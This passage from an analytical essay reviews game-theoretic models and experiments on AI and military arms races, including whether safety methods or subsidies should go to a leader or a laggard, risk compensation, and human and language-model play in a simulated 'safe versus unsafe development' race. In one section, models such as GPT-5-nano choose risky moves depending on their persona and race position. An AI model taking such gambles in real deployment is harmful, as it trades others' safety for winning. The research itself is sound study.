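| Enmity (e) | No help | Help for the laggard | Help for both | Help for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33% | 55% | 17% | 0% |
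| 0.5 | 60% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 78% | 78% | 72% | 71% |

At e = 0.5, a laggard without help would have to lower its safety to 0.2 to overtake a leader with a safety of 0.4, and winning that way is worth no more to the laggard than losing. With the new method, it can overtake at a safety of 0.25, which is worth more than losing. To deter the laggard from doing so, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.33.

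Help for the laggard does the most damage when enmity is fairly low. At e = 0.3, the laggard would want to overtake only if it could win reasonably safely, and the method makes that possible. At e = 0.9, the method hardly changes the threat, because the laggard would already accept almost any danger to win. The leader is therefore already close to a safety level of 0.2, at which the laggard could not catch up even if it took no precautions.

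Help can also leave the laggard worse off. At e = 0.5, its expected payoff falls from 0.20 to 0.17 if it alone receives the method, because the leader becomes more dangerous. If the leader alone receives it, the laggard's payoff rises to 0.33, so a laggard that understood this would prefer that the method go to the leader.

Publishing a method is safer than giving it only to the laggard, but the two sides may not benefit equally. Suppose that it lowers the leader's cost of safety by a fraction a and the laggard's by a fraction b. The same indifference condition shows that the risk falls if

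a > (1 − e) × b.

At e = 0.5, the leader has to save more than half as much as the laggard. If the laggard saves 20%, for example, the leader has to save more than 10%. Publishing a method the leader already has saves the leader nothing, so it helps only the laggard.

Very large help can create a second equilibrium, in which the laggard wins with complete safety. With the same gap and e = 0.5, this happens if safety costs the laggard no more than 30% of what it costs the leader. The leader could overtake only by lowering its own safety to 0.5 or less, and it is at least as well off losing to a completely safe laggard. However, the first equilibrium still exists, and if the competitors settled on it with the laggard's cost at exactly 30% of the leader's, the risk would be 76%.

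### How luck changes the result

In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, a laggard with a slightly lower score has no chance at all. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the choice between safety and speed but added luck. If the leader's score is higher than the laggard's by an amount L, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−m × L)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. When m is close to zero, scores hardly matter and both sides are completely safe, since cutting corners gains them almost nothing. As m grows without limit, the side with the higher score always wins, and the model gives the same result as Armstrong and colleagues.

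Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and they expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939–1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to predict fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. The United States greatly increased funding for its bomb project and later went ahead with the first test despite safety fears.

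They did not study competitors with different costs of safety, but adding these to their model is straightforward. Let s₁ and k₁ be the leader's safety and cost factor, and s₂ and k₂ the laggard's. A competitor keeps lowering its safety until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the added danger. Unless one side is already completely safe, the two choices satisfy

m × k₁ × (1 − P) × (s₁ − (1 − e) × s₂) = 1

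m × k₂ × P × (s₂ − (1 − e) × s₁) = 1.

The next table gives the risk for the same gap of 0.2, with e = 0.5 and k = 0.8 for whoever receives help. If both sides were equally careful and had the same cost of safety, the leader would win 88% of the time at m = 10 and 73% of the time at m = 5.

| Decisiveness | No help | Help for the laggard | Help for both | Help for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
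| Higher score always wins | 60% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| m = 10 | 51% | 52% | 39% | 31% |
| m = 5 | 15% | 10% | 4% | 6% |

At m = 10, helping the laggard raises the risk by only about one percentage point. The leader's safety falls from 0.53 to 0.50, while the laggard's rises from 0.41 to 0.45. Since the laggard now wins more than a third of the time, its extra caution offsets most of the drop in the leader's safety.

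At m = 5, helping the laggard lowers the risk. The leader's safety stays near 0.89, while the laggard's rises from 0.78 to 0.91. The best policy is to give the method to both sides. The case against helping the laggard is therefore strongest near the end of a race, when everyone knows what needs to be done and a small lead decides the outcome. It is weaker early in a race, when either side might win by luck and the laggard's own safety matters too much to neglect.

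### A leader that stops pausing

A leader may also become less careful suddenly as the gap shrinks. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when two states are almost level, and their formulas show how small the gap must be before the leader starts to do so.

Under the assumptions used earlier to compare an uneven contest with an even one, a leader facing a racing laggard pauses if the laggard would have less than about a 10% chance of winning were both to pause. As help raises that chance from 5% towards 10%, the overall risk of catastrophe rises from 2.9% to about 5%, because a racing laggard wins more often. Just past 10%, the leader no longer pauses and the risk jumps to 15%.

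A small amount of help could therefore do little harm or a great deal, depending on how close the leader already is to that point. The sharp jump comes partly from the assumption that states can only race or pause. A leader with intermediate options would probably give up its caution more gradually.

The Manhattan Project offers some historical support. The United States was ahead of Germany but did not know by how much. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he urged the government to delay until his colleagues had done more calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to press ahead partly to uncertainty about German progress. But they also note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so a leader may be careless even when a wide gap gives it time to be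 careful.

### Subsidising the stronger or the weaker side

Jensen and colleagues ask directly which competitor an outsider should help, but their help is cheaper computing power. As before, θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance:

q₁ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂).

Under this rule, a developer with half its rival's performance still wins a third of the time. The winner receives 1 and a loser receives 0. Everyone loses d if there is a disaster, and each developer also pays for the computing power it buys.

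Jensen and colleagues calculate the overall risk in two ways. In their main version, each developer has its own independent chance of causing a disaster, whether or not it wins. If two developers are each 80% likely to avoid one, the chance that both do is 64%. In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. Which assumption is used affects who should receive help.

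Cheaper computing power can lower safety even when no developer's position in the race changes. If a developer doubles the computing power it puts into both performance and safety, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ), where α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power. With α = β = 0.5, the odds rise by 19% if θ is 0.5 and fall by 16% if θ is 1.5. When two competitors are identical, making computing power cheaper for both lowers safety whenever θ is above α/β, because performance then grows faster than their ability to keep it safe.

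A large enough subsidy to just one developer can bring the probability of safety as close to 1 as the helper likes. The recipient gains enough of an advantage to stop worrying about competition and can spend its cheap computing power on safety. Jensen and colleagues note that this works for the weaker developer as well as for the stronger one. But a smaller subsidy can make the race closer or more intense and reduce safety unless θ is low.

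This result also assumes that developers value performance only because it helps them win. If they also value a more powerful system for its own sake, a developer with no serious rival may still push ahead too fast.

Few helpers can offer an overwhelming subsidy, so Jensen and colleagues also compare moderate ones. In their main example, one developer is twice as productive as the other (its B is twice as high), and whoever receives the subsidy pays half price for computing power. If β = 0.5, both developers spend the same amount of money on performance, and neither changes its budget, the stronger developer wins 67% of the time without a subsidy, 74% if it receives the subsidy, and 59% if the weaker developer does. In the full model, both developers then adjust how much they spend on safety and performance.

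If the two developers' risks are independent and θ is low, subsidising the weaker developer is better than subsidising the stronger one. Safety is cheap enough in this case for both to invest in it, but a subsidy to the stronger developer widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to cut corners, as in the case for helping the laggard.

When θ is fairly high, subsidising only the stronger developer is the best policy in this example. The weaker developer has a strong incentive to neglect safety with or without help, so the subsidy does more good by relieving the pressure on the stronger one. When θ is very high, subsidising the stronger developer is still better than subsidising the weaker one, but giving no subsidy is better than either, because cheap computing power would allow more performance than the developers could keep safe.

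If only the winner can cause a disaster, the case for helping the leader is even stronger. Subsidising the more productive developer is then better than subsidising its rival whenever θ is above −1. For θ to fall below −1, doubling a system's performance would have to more than double its odds of being safe, with the same computing power devoted to safety. Very few technologies are likely to meet that condition. But in some of the cases where subsidising the leader is better than subsidising its rival, a helper should subsidise neither.

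A helper might prefer the more careful developer to the stronger one. Jensen and colleagues compare two developers that are equally good at safety but disagree about how hard it is. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, subsidizing the developer that expects safety to be hard works better, because its rival thinks safety takes almost no effort and would invest too little in it. When the disagreement is smaller, helping the less worried developer is sometimes safer.

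When developers differ in how much they would suffer from a disaster, helping the more cautious one can push its reckless rival to cut corners to keep up. Subsidising the reckless developer instead lets it spend more on safety, and the cautious one gives up little of its own safety to compete. Being the more responsible side therefore does not by itself make a leader a good recipient of help.

### What the subsidy results leave open

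Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations exactly, so they used a program that starts from a guess about each developer's spending, calculates each one's best response to the other, and repeats the calculation until the choices stop changing. They accept a claim if it holds at every combination of values they test, and they describe their claims as robust observations, not mathematical proofs. The example with a half-price subsidy uses a single set of values for most of the other quantities, so the points where the best policy changes are not estimates for a real race.

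A bigger limit for the question of safety help is that the subsidy buys computing power, which the recipient can use for speed as well as safety. Sharing safety methods with one developer would instead give it a higher A or a lower θ than its rival. None of the paper's main claims compares developers that actually differ in this way.

Their equations suggest that the two kinds of help overlap. With α = 0.5, doubling A lets a developer keep the same performance and the same odds of avoiding a disaster with a quarter of the computing power it used to spend on safety. It can then move some of the computing power it saves to performance. In a military programme, a better method for testing a targeting system could similarly free engineers and test ranges for work on a more powerful version. The worry about narrowing the gap therefore applies to safety methods too, but only to the extent that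 the recipient uses the freed resources to move faster.

In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen adds that a race can be especially dangerous when one side is only slightly ahead, because the laggard may then find it worthwhile to trade safety for performance to catch up. He doubts that changing prices alone is a promising way to make a race safer. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better, since the recipient could not spend all of the help on speed.

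### Concentration, or no lead at all

The case for helping the leader is partly a case for having fewer serious competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and supports a similar conclusion. In the model, when a fixed amount of resources is divided among more firms, they put less of it into safety and more into speed. If there are enough firms, they race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. Merging firms can therefore improve welfare. But giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of firms.

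Fudenberg and Koh find that tied companies can both hold back if the danger is great enough, though this becomes harder when they can hide their progress. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race in which no company can get ahead. Three companies start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the model's values partly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With these values, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three companies together, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Gan presents these figures as an illustration, not a forecast.

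Gan shows that if every company published its capability findings immediately, all three would slow to that safer pace without any rule. A company that sped up would gain no lead, because its rivals would advance just as much. It would also bear all of the danger its research added, instead of only a share.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, two equal teams take no precautions, because either can win by being slightly less safe than the other. Closing the gap is dangerous there because a new one can open at any moment. Gan's companies are safer only because sharing continues throughout the race. He notes that real publication falls short of this because it is delayed, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read the results. Sharing only assurance methods would not have the same effect, since each side could still keep its capability advances to itself and try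 to pull ahead.

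## The case for waiting: small safety gains can invite more risk

Researchers who make a dangerous system somewhat safer may sometimes do better to keep the method private, no matter who would receive it. Rivals that had avoided the system may start using it, and the extra use can cause more harm than the method prevents. On this view, researchers should wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to lower the risk even after competitors respond. The argument comes mainly from Stafford and colleagues, whose model also supports helping some laggards.

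### When a safer weapon makes the race more dangerous

Stafford and colleagues varied the full implementation risk (δ0), which is the chance of disaster when a competitor deploys its most capable version, and held everything else fixed. In the example, deploying one level below the maximum carries a 5% risk of disaster (δ1 = 0.05), and each competitor has a 25% chance per period of moving up a level (α = 0.25). An attempt with a version of capability 1 fails to settle the race 50% of the time (σ1 = 0.5), and an attempt with capability 2 fails 5% of the time (σ2 = 0.05). The leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3.

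If the full implementation risk is above about 20%, neither side deploys anything while there is a gap, and both deploy the simpler version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits while the leader deploys the simpler version, and both deploy the more powerful one if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both sides deploy the most powerful version they can build at every stage.

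Solving the model for several values gives these risks of disaster over the whole race, with a more hostile pair of rivals in the last column:

| Full implementation risk | Overall risk at e = 0.3 | Overall risk at e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 32% | 3.7% | 11.3% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| 19% | 9.6% | 20.3% |
| 15% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

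At e = 0.3, an advance that cuts the full implementation risk from 25% to 15% raises the overall risk from 3.7% to 16%. Further progress helps, but even at 6% the race is more dangerous than it was when both sides were afraid to use their best weapons.

Proposition 1 in the working paper describes this pattern for a tie. If δ1 is low enough and σ1 is in a middle range, the overall risk rises with the full implementation risk, δ0, until δ0 reaches a threshold. The overall risk then drops to a lower level and stays there as δ0 increases further. With e = 0.3, the threshold is 21%, and the overall risk falls from about 22% to 8.7% as δ0 passes it.

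If both tied rivals use the simpler version, each has an expected payoff of −0.224. A rival that switches to the powerful version goes first and nearly always settles the race, so its expected payoff is about −δ0 − 0.014. Switching is better once δ0 falls below the threshold of 0.21, but the other side then has a reason to switch too. At δ0 = 0.20, both switch and each has an expected payoff of −0.329, so the safety advance leaves both worse off.

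The same reasoning explains why the leader changes its behaviour at about 20%, even though the safety of its simpler version has not changed. The leader wants to win before the laggard catches up if a tie would lead both sides to use their most powerful weapons, but it can wait for complete mastery if a tie would be fairly safe.

More hostile rivals need a smaller safety gain before they take risks. When hostility (e) is 0.6, the laggard starts to deploy once the full implementation risk falls below about 31%, and tied rivals switch to the powerful version below about 34%. At 25%, everyone is already using the most dangerous version available, so a cut to 15% lowers the overall risk from 26.7% to 16%. The advance is therefore clearly worth sharing at this level of hostility, although it does great harm when e is 0.3.

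Stafford and colleagues conclude that a safety advance has to be larger to make the race safer when enmity is low. If the bitter pair started with a full implementation risk of 40%, where they too are fairly cautious, the advance would have to bring that risk below about 7.6%. For the less hostile pair, no advance in the model's range is large enough, since the powerful version can't become safer than the simpler one, which has a 5% risk. Proposition 1 also holds when a disaster harms only the competitor that causes it, and when there are more than two competitors.

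### Does it matter who receives the advance?

Stafford and colleagues assume that a safety advance reaches both competitors. Letting δ0 differ between them models an advance that reaches only one. The next table gives the overall risk when the recipient's full implementation risk falls from 25% to 15%.

| Who receives the advance | Overall risk at e = 0.3 | Overall risk at e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
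| Nobody | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| Leader only | 9.7% | 16.6% |
| Both | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Laggard only | 26.2% | 26.2% |

At e = 0.3, withholding the advance is best, no matter who would get it. Giving it to the laggard alone does the most damage because the laggard becomes willing to deploy. Most of the added danger comes from the leader, which responds by using its own powerful weapon, still with a 25% risk of disaster, to win before the laggard can act.

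Withholding help is the worst choice at e = 0.6, but the laggard's share of the help does little good. 95% of the time, the leader's weapon settles the race before the laggard gets a turn, so the leader's safety matters far more. Helping the laggard worked so well in the earlier case with e = 0.95 because the leader preferred its simpler weapon.

### How competition uses up a safety gain

Companies and states can often adjust an AI system's performance in small steps rather than choosing between a few versions. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe modelled this in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. An interactive version, GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, opens with a puzzling scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet a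 few years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains the puzzle with a curve showing the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough shifts the curve, so a developer that kept the same performance would be safer. But it could instead build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. If its rivals do that, it will fall behind unless it raises its performance too.

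A made-up contest between two identical companies shows how the whole gain can disappear. Each chooses a performance p, and its system causes a disaster with probability p/A if it wins, where A measures how much is known about safety. A company receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 otherwise. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, so the first company's expected payoff is

p₁/(p₁ + p₂) × (1 − p₁/A).

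In equilibrium, both companies choose p = A/3, so the risk of disaster is one third whatever A is. Doubling A doubles performance without changing the risk.

But performance eventually reaches what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further increases become prohibitively costly. If the boundary in this example is 20, the companies reach it when A is 60. After that, they can't turn additional safety knowledge into performance, so the risk falls.

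The table also shows a second contest, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference in performance instead of the ratio. Here, the first company wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.1 × (p₁ − p₂))). The last column is for companies that ignore the risk of disaster and always choose the highest performance they can reach.

| Safety knowledge (A) | Risk, ratio contest | Risk, difference contest | Risk if both ignore disaster |
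|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 40 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90 | 22% | 22% | 22% |

Companies that ignore the danger benefit from every safety improvement, because they were already at the boundary. Modeling Cooperation reaches the same counter-intuitive conclusion from the full model, that safety improvements may be most useful when developers are not safety-conscious. Small improvements are riskiest among developers that are already fairly careful and still have a lot of performance to gain.

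In a race, this rule favours helping a laggard that is already gambling over helping one that is holding back. It gives little reason to favour laggards in general, since a leader can also be at the boundary. Lawfare reports that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that in military AI "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. A military that acted on this view would be a good recipient of safety help, whether it was ahead or behind. But public statements are weak evidence of how much testing a military does before it fields a weapon.

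### How likely is a net increase in risk?

In the difference contest, better safety knowledge at first raises the risk from 33% to 50%. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase like this "highly unlikely" in practice. In the tradeoff model, it happens only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins. The group expects competition to erode safety gains, sometimes completely, but seldom to reverse them.

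The jumps in Stafford and colleagues' model occur for a different reason, which is that competitors choose between a few versions with very different risks, so a small advance can push both sides from one version to another at once. This may describe a decision to remove human control from a weapon better than it describes the gradual improvement of a commercial chatbot. Stafford and colleagues noted in 2022 that major militaries had held back from using fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, and worried that partial progress might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough when substantial dangers remained. More reliable automation of nuclear command could have a similar effect.

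Measurements from other fields mostly suggest that risk compensation is partial. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, but many later studies found little or no such effect. The evidence for a large effect seems strongest in stock-car racing, where going slightly faster can noticeably improve a driver's chance of winning. A race for military advantage is more like stock-car racing than ordinary driving. People can also take years to respond to a safety improvement, so a study done soon afterward may miss the effect.

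Direct evidence about AI is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han ran a race experiment with three levels of private risk and found that unsafe choices varied with the state of the competition, not the level of risk. This counts against strong risk compensation, at least in a game where a player's recklessness harms only that player.

Safety work also lowers the risk overall in the race that Gan models. Forcing every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. That is a large improvement, but a common limit on speed lowers the risk far more. Extra computing power for safety has diminishing returns in this model, where five times as much makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. Gan also argues that the safety audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed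 in September 2026, can lower the risk but will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up.

### Advances that encourage restraint

A researcher who worries about risk compensation can work on a different problem instead of withholding results. For example, they can make the simpler version of the technology safer, which Stafford and colleagues recommend in some cases. In their example with e = 0.3, the overall risk is 9.6% if the powerful version's risk is 19% and the simpler version's is 5%. Lowering the simpler version's risk to 2% reduces the overall risk to 3.2%, partly because tied rivals no longer switch to the powerful version. Lowering the powerful version's risk to 15% instead raises the overall risk to 16%.

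But this kind of help can also be too small. In the same example, if the full implementation risk is 25%, the leader waits when the simpler version's risk is 5%. If that risk is cut to 4%, the leader deploys the simpler version, and the overall risk rises from 3.7% to 6.5%. The race becomes safer than it was only if the simpler version's risk falls below about 2.3%.

Fudenberg and Koh find a sharper contrast between two kinds of safety progress. Suppose that once the leading company passes their safety threshold, disaster strikes at a constant rate λ. Safety research raises the threshold at speed g, compared with a maximum speed of 1 for the companies. A company's profits grow at rate a with its own capability and shrink at rate b with its rival's. Two companies that start level at the threshold can then agree to keep pace with it only if

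λ ≥ (1 − g) × (a − b),

and a race in which both always go at full speed is an equilibrium only if

λ ≤ (1 − g) × a.

Suppose a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With λ = 1.2, the companies can keep to the threshold and face no risk, and a permanent race is not an equilibrium. An advance that reduces λ to 0.4 makes any given overshoot less dangerous, but the companies can no longer sustain restraint. If they race forever, disaster is eventually certain. Faster safety research that raises g to 0.7 lowers the cutoffs to 0.3 and 0.6, so restraint becomes possible again even with λ at 0.4, though racing also remains an equilibrium.

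In this model, it is safer to help companies handle more capable systems properly, and sooner, than to reduce the harm when they exceed what they can handle. A real method may do both. For example, a better way to test a targeting system could raise the level of autonomy that a military can handle and also reduce the harm from exceeding that level.

### The cost of holding back

Withholding a safety advance raises the risk if rivals are going to deploy anyway. The advance in the earlier example would cut the full implementation risk from 25% to 15%. When e is 0.6, withholding it keeps the overall risk about 11 percentage points higher than releasing it would, but when e is 0.3, releasing it raises the overall risk by about 12 points. A researcher who could not tell which pair of rivals they faced should therefore publish if they thought the hostile pair, with e at 0.6, was at least slightly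 more likely.

There is a similar disagreement over AI safety research in general. Wei Dai, in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers can see from those that are obscure to them. Leaders are unlikely to let a system be deployed with an obvious unsolved problem, so solving that problem brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the hidden ones. Dai concludes that work on the most visible problems may do more harm than good, and that exposing a hidden problem is almost as valuable as solving it.

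Several readers replied that leaders do not hold back in this way. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler". If visible problems do not delay deployment, solving them does not speed it up. Dai also acknowledges an objection, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that researchers may need to solve the visible problems first to learn how to tackle the obscure ones. The same could be true of assurance methods, since keeping an early version secret would keep other researchers from testing and improving it.

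A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that one developer's refusal will stop a military. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) reports that the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. But Anthropic's refusal concerned the use of its models, and a new safety method might be harder to replace than a model.

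Strong enough rules can make the choice between releasing a safety advance and delaying it less stark. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models companies that create general-purpose AI and specialists that adapt it for particular uses. In the model, weak safety standards can backfire if they apply only to the specialists, while suitable standards for both groups act as a commitment and can improve both safety and performance. Similarly, if a safety advance might tempt rivals to use a more dangerous weapon, they could agree to limit the weapon's deployment until it meets a much higher standard. Researchers could then share partial results without waiting for a nearly perfect method.

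## Do competitors who are behind really take more risk?

The case for helping the laggard depends on capable competitors cutting corners when they are behind. Experiments and field studies give this some support. People who are slightly behind in a contest often take more risk, but the effect is usually small, and some people give up instead. A rival's latest move may also affect risk-taking more than the size of the gap does.

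### People in a simplified AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, put them in pairs and asked each to run a company competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. They could see each other's earlier choices and progress. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

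The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each. Each round also paid a small amount, always more for Unsafe. Against a rival who chose Safe, Unsafe paid 2.4 points and Safe paid 1. Against a rival who chose Unsafe, Unsafe paid 2 points and Safe paid 0.6.

The drawback of Unsafe development was the risk of a setback, in which a player lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, someone who chose Unsafe a third of the time had a 20% chance of a setback. Only winners and tied players ran this risk, so losers kept their round payments. A setback never harmed the rival.

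The table shows what a player can expect to earn in a nine-round race if both sides make the same choice every time.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Player Unsafe, rival Safe | Player Safe, rival Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

With a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, always choosing Unsafe is worse than always choosing Safe against a Safe rival, but better against an Unsafe one. A player needs only one Unsafe choice to win by half a step against a rival that always chooses Safe. Even with a maximum of 90%, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 points. A second Unsafe choice lowers the expected score to 89. A player who has taken the lead therefore has a good reason to go back to Safe, while the other player needs an Unsafe choice to catch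 up.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, choosing Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. How much risk a player took in an earlier gambling task also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The group with a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which looks like modest risk compensation. A winner who chose Unsafe as often as the average player would still have been much safer in this group, with a 6% chance of a setback instead of 51% in the 90% group. But the researchers added the 10% group after the others had played, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 43% in the 90% group.

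### How much did falling behind matter?

Fernández Domingos and Han found the result about falling behind in an exploratory analysis, which they ran after their predictions failed. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The effect of a player's position depended on what had happened in the previous round. The next table shows the coefficients of their most detailed regression as changes in the odds of choosing Unsafe.

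| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

After a round in which both had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead, as the theory predicts. The coefficient is −0.296 and its p-value is 0.048, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05. If the regression leaves out players' first-round choices, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and the p-value rises to 0.113.

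Players who had just chosen Unsafe showed the opposite tendency and were more likely to choose it again the further ahead they were. The evidence for this difference is firmer (coefficient 0.466, p = 0.011). In simpler regressions that estimate one effect of position for all players, those ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often than those behind, or about as often. So the evidence that laggards gamble is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests.

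The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one. Copying makes sense in this game because always playing Unsafe beats always playing Safe against an Unsafe rival at every level of risk.

However, Fernández Domingos and Han also ran an analysis that gives each pair of players its own baseline. In that analysis, the effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large as in the most detailed regression (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may come from pairs that played Unsafe more often throughout. The effect of position after mutual Safe play hardly changes, but its p-value is 0.064.

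If players copy each other, convincing them that their rivals are being careful may do more good than changing the gap between them. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency, monitoring and credible commitments for this reason.

It is also unclear how many trailing players were really gambling. A player who stays behind can't suffer a setback, so Unsafe choices can't hurt them. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds. Matching the rival gives an expected 6.8 points, but a player who chooses Unsafe in eight rounds and Safe in one is certain to lose the race but keeps 16.6 points. In the race that Stafford and colleagues model, by contrast, a laggard suffers from any disaster it causes. If a setback in the experiment hit both sides, players might be more careful, or they might see less point in caution because the rival could ruin them anyway.

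### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same game with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people.

Models also differed in what influenced their choices. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, regardless of its position in the race. The gap was the best predictor of GPT-5-nano's next choice. The best predictor for people was the rival's last move, which Pham and colleagues found to be more than three times as informative as the gap.

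They then ran races with three to five players for two of the models. In some of these races, they gave each company's executive a short persona describing how willing that person was to take risks. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices by position, counting a player tied for first as a leader.

| Model and persona | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no persona | 20% | 30% | 33% |
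| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no persona | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Without a persona, GPT-5-nano behaves roughly as the theory predicts, while position makes little difference to GPT-5.4-nano. With a risk-seeking persona, GPT-5-nano appears to become more reckless when it is ahead. Pham and colleagues suspect that recklessness instead tends to put players ahead, because unsafe choices move them forward faster.

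Comparing leaders with laggards can be misleading. Suppose one company chooses Unsafe 80% of the time and its rival 40%, regardless of who is ahead. After five rounds, the first company is ahead 86% of the time and behind only 4%. In the sixth round, leaders would therefore choose Unsafe 78% of the time and laggards 42%. Even if falling behind made each company ten percentage points more likely to choose Unsafe in that round, the laggards' figure would rise only to 52%, so leaders would still look more reckless.

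The same problem affects the data on people. Pham and colleagues report that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Unsafe choices help players win, so this result does not contradict the idea that falling behind encourages risk.

The experiments with language models are weak evidence about laggards for two other reasons. In the models that Pham and colleagues tested with a full range of personas, switching from the most cautious persona to the most risk-seeking one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than any difference between positions. They also asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison, questions about the game. It correctly answered 97% of those about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. A model can therefore make plausible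 choices without tracking whether it is winning.

### Weightlifters a few places behind

In sport, the same person can be ahead and behind on the same day, so researchers can separate the effect of position from that of temperament. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Their data cover 3,763 athletes, counting anyone who changed weight category as a new athlete.

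A lifter gets three attempts at each of two lifts, and the best successful attempt at each counts towards the final score. Before every attempt, the lifter announces a weight. A heavier weight brings a larger gain if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail. The announcement shows how much risk the lifter is choosing to take, separately from how well the lift goes. The average lifter's best and worst positions during a competition were more than six places apart, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same athlete at different ranks in the same competition.

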